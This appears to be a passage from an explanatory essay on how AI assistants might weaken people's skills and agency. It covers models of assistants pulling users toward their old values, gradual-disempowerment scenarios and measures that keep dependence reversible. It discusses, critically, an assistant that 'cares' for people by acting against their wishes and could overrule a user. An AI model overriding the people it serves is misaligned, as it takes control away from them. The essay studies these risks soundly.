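As before, λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it pulls the user towards its picture. The new term, w, is how fast the user adapts to conditions. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of friends. The assistant builds M from what the user valued earlier, so it pulls the user back towards those earlier values. The paper calls α "alignment strength" but acknowledges that this usage may not be standard, and "influence" would be clearer.

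Suppose that, as drafted letters become common, Ana's friends care more and more about hearing from people in their own words. The values that would serve her friendships best then move one unit per step, in a constant direction. After a while, Ana and her assistant both move at that speed too, but some distance behind. With λ = 0.1, the assistant moves by a tenth of its distance from Ana at each step, so it has to be 10 units behind her to keep up. From there, it pulls her back by 10α units. She has to make up for that and still advance by one, so w times her own lag must equal 1 + 10α. In general:

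Ana's lag behind conditions = (α + λ) / (λw)

assistant's lag behind Ana = 1 / λ

With w = 0.05, this gives the following lags, measured in steps of drift.

| Strength of the pull, α | Ana behind conditions | Assistant behind conditions | Gap between Ana and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 (the default) | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 130 | 10 |

In this model, how often people use the assistant depends only on the last column. With the paper's default settings, Ana uses it 99.8% of the time whether she is 20 steps behind or 120, but the fit between her values and her circumstances falls from 0.997 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Ana is right that the assistant understands her, but neither she nor the assistant has kept up with her friends.

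Two extensions of the model make the trap worse. In the first, the assistant also filters what Ana learns about the world. If half the weight in what she sees comes from its picture of her, her lag at the default settings rises from 40 steps to 90. In the second, institutions adapt to what people already value, so individuals' lags slow change across society. When institutions respond as fast as individuals adapt and assistants exert no pull, norms change at half the pace that outside conditions would set. They change at a third of that pace with a pull of 0.1, and at a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

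These results depend on the assumption that conditions determine a best set of values and that people are better off moving towards it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this assumption is a problem. If society were drifting towards contempt for human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values would protect them, but the model would classify it as harmful.

The model also includes values but not skills, and no loss in it is permanent. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system always settles again after a shock, though this may take a long time. The model therefore supports the premise that approval can hide a problem, but not the premise that the damage is hard to undo.

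They suggest weakening the pull whenever a user's values lag behind conditions. The assistant would then have to judge which values suit current conditions, and would in effect be deciding that Ana's were out of date. Faster learning would also reduce her lag, without requiring that judgement. With α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120 steps to 40. But if Ana develops a growing taste for being looked after, the assistant will adapt to that more quickly too.

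### From individuals to whole societies

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "human enfeeblement" for scenarios in which AI assistance or interference makes people physically or mentally weaker. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds a scenario in which know-how erodes as people delegate important functions to AI, until humanity can no longer govern itself.

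*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes the process in more detail. Society's problems become faster and more complex, and people hand more functions to AI "out of convenience". They can then manage the resulting complexity only by relying on AI even more. With machines doing nearly all intellectual work, people have little reason to learn anything, and eventually they no longer understand how their civilisation works or control it effectively.

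In this account, people mostly approve of their dependence on AI at first, because they rely on it for convenience. Their approval matters less later on. Once nobody can run the power grid without AI, people may accept the arrangement just because they have no alternative.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with power more than competence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. AI could remove that need. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence in one system to spread to the others, for example when companies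 use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even if they were still comfortable.

This could happen without anyone endorsing it. A firm that kept its human managers on principle might lose to one that replaced them with AI, even if the second firm's staff disliked the change. But the process would be harder to stop if people approved of their dependence. People who are happy with their AI companions, advisers and entertainment have less reason to use their votes or their money to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A student who gives up Portuguese for this reason misses out on the skill before she has relied on an assistant for anything.

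Kulveit and colleagues define a system as aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want, but they note that culture shapes those wants. If people came to want whatever an AI-run economy supplied, that economy would count as aligned even though they had lost all influence over it. Whether it served them would be as uncertain as whether Ana's assistant serves her.

People can also have competence or power without the other. A king who can't cook can have others cook for him, while a skilled hand-weaver may have no say in the trade's future. But a lack of either tends to weaken the other. Voters who don't understand how an economy works will struggle to correct it, and people without influence have less reason to learn how it works.

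Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI agents replace people outright, teams of people and assistants will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win, and their members regularly send out work that doesn't reflect what they value, the economy could drift away from human values even while everyone still has a job.

None of this is certain to happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human power. Even if AI keeps improving, the scenarios also depend on institutions not reacting in time, an assumption that is harder to support.

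### Could a perfectly aligned assistant enfeeble people?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems can reduce people's agency even while doing what people intend, and that developers should therefore treat preserving agency as a separate goal. Whether this applies to a perfectly aligned assistant depends on what "perfectly aligned" means.

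Alignment could mean that people approve of the assistant's effects on them afterwards. By this standard, a perfectly aligned assistant could enfeeble people. Suppose that after the letters, Ana's assistant takes over her money, then her medical decisions, then her choice of whom to vote for, and that she is glad each time. The assistant passes the test every time, although she ends up deciding almost nothing herself. Her approval might even be reasonable at each step. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a situation in which AI becomes so much better at making decisions that people can keep control of their lives only by accepting worse outcomes.

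Perfect alignment could instead mean that the assistant does what people would want if they knew all the facts, had reflected fully, and nobody had influenced their answer. By this definition, a perfectly aligned assistant cannot cause harmful dependence. If Ana would reject her dependence after such reflection, the assistant that caused it was not perfectly aligned, and if she would accept it, then by her own best judgement it does her no harm.

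However, nobody can yet check whether a real assistant meets this standard. Ana has already spent a year with the assistant, which may have shaped her answers. A developer could question her after a month of practice, or question similar people who had never used an assistant, and this would catch some failures. But everyone's values are shaped by outside influences, so even a perfect experimenter would have to decide which ones to remove.

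The standard can also fail when it is applied to one person at a time. Suppose each of a thousand doctors would, after full reflection, happily let her skill at reading scans lapse, provided some colleagues kept theirs. If each doctor's assistant lets her skill lapse, nobody keeps it. To meet each doctor's condition, the assistants would have to coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about civilisation as a whole, which they think could drift away from human interests even while every AI system successfully pursued its assigned goals.

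In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) doubts that people have fully formed values for an assistant to discover. Rousse argues that people form values by practising skills such as noticing what matters, putting a vague concern into words, committing themselves without guarantees, and making and keeping promises to others. An assistant that drafts people's messages could interrupt this process. If it does, Ana has lost both fluency and a way of finding out what she thought about her own news, which she used to do by writing to her aunt. She might then be less able to do the reflection that the second standard requires.

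Rousse offers no evidence that drafting tools have this effect. Researchers could test for it by asking people about a difficult family matter after they had either written about it themselves or sent a draft the tool had written.

Rousse wants assistants to care for people instead of catering to them. Following the writer Brian Christian, Rousse observes that good carers often act against someone's immediate wishes to help them flourish. Parents do this with some success. But a carer needs a view of what is good for the other person, and an assistant with the wrong view could be as hard to live with as one that always said yes. Tomasz, the retired teacher who refuses to dictate his letters, might not find out whether his assistant had the right view until after it had overruled him.

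### Why the slide might stop

People have lost many skills, such as navigating by the stars, without becoming enfeebled. Park and colleagues place calculators in the safe region of their model, partly because average mathematics scores in rich countries fell by only 5.6% over two decades. This is weak evidence because many other things affect those scores, but few would argue that calculators have left people helpless.

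Depending on doctors and other specialists is also safer than it looks to any one person, because society as a whole keeps the skill. That changes if AI replaces the specialists too, but the argument for enfeeblement holds only if this happens in many fields at once.

People might also use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of their model. When AI took over one skill and people spent all the saved time on the other, their average capability rose slightly above its level without AI. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed. So this defence holds only as long as people can find worthwhile things to do that AI can't do better, or that they want to do anyway.

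It is easy to underestimate how much people want to do things that machines could do for them. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still study openings and enter tournaments. The programmers who tried an assistant trained to stop at real decisions mostly preferred it to one that did more. Competition could therefore reward assistants that leave people something to do, at least in activities they enjoy. It is less likely to protect skills that few people enjoy using, such as checking a pension statement.

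Assistants can also teach. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the assistant's work while delegating, the low-skill outcome remained but was less severe. If learning from the assistant is as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything settles at half the assistant's skill instead of at zero. That much skill could be enough to notice a bad letter, but perhaps not a subtly wrong diagnosis.

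### What keeps dependence reversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of ever restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. By this standard, a society could depend heavily on AI and still be able to recover.

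The models and cases suggest what would preserve that ability. For a hospital that uses AI to find growths in the bowel, it would include the following:

- Some doctors can still do the examination well unaided, and they train others.
- The rest practise without the AI often enough to stay competent.
- The hospital measures their unaided performance, instead of waiting for complaints or asking whether they feel capable.
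- It can switch suppliers or turn the system off without closing the clinic.
- People who understand the work have the authority to change what the system aims at.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger proposed making this kind of measurement across whole populations, covering attention span, literacy, numeracy, memory and social skills, to detect a general decline. Such measures would matter most where people endorse their dependence, because they could reveal a decline even if no one was unhappy.

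Practice may have to take up a good deal of time. In simulations by Park and colleagues with AI at 90% of expert level, human capability settled at 0.159 of its maximum. Doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raised this to 0.305, which is 92% higher but still less than a third of the maximum. Doing two fifths raised it to 0.528. Occasional AI failures also helped, by forcing people to practise. The model is simplified, so the exact numbers mean little, but the results suggest that a yearly drill wouldn't be enough.

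Practice without AI can sometimes harm other people. If doctors find fewer growths without AI, they are more likely to miss one in patients examined on practice days. The hospital could reduce this harm by having the AI review each examination afterwards, or by using recorded cases for practice. Similarly, the US aviation regulator recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during the quieter parts of a flight, when mistakes are easier to correct.

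In Huang and Vishnoi's model, whether a learner starts by practicing or delegating can determine which side of the boundary they end up on, and so whether they gain lasting skill. A hospital would also find it easier to start practice days while its older doctors still remember working unaided. Later, there might be nobody left to run the training, and staff who were all pleased with the AI might feel that practice days made their work worse for one day a week.
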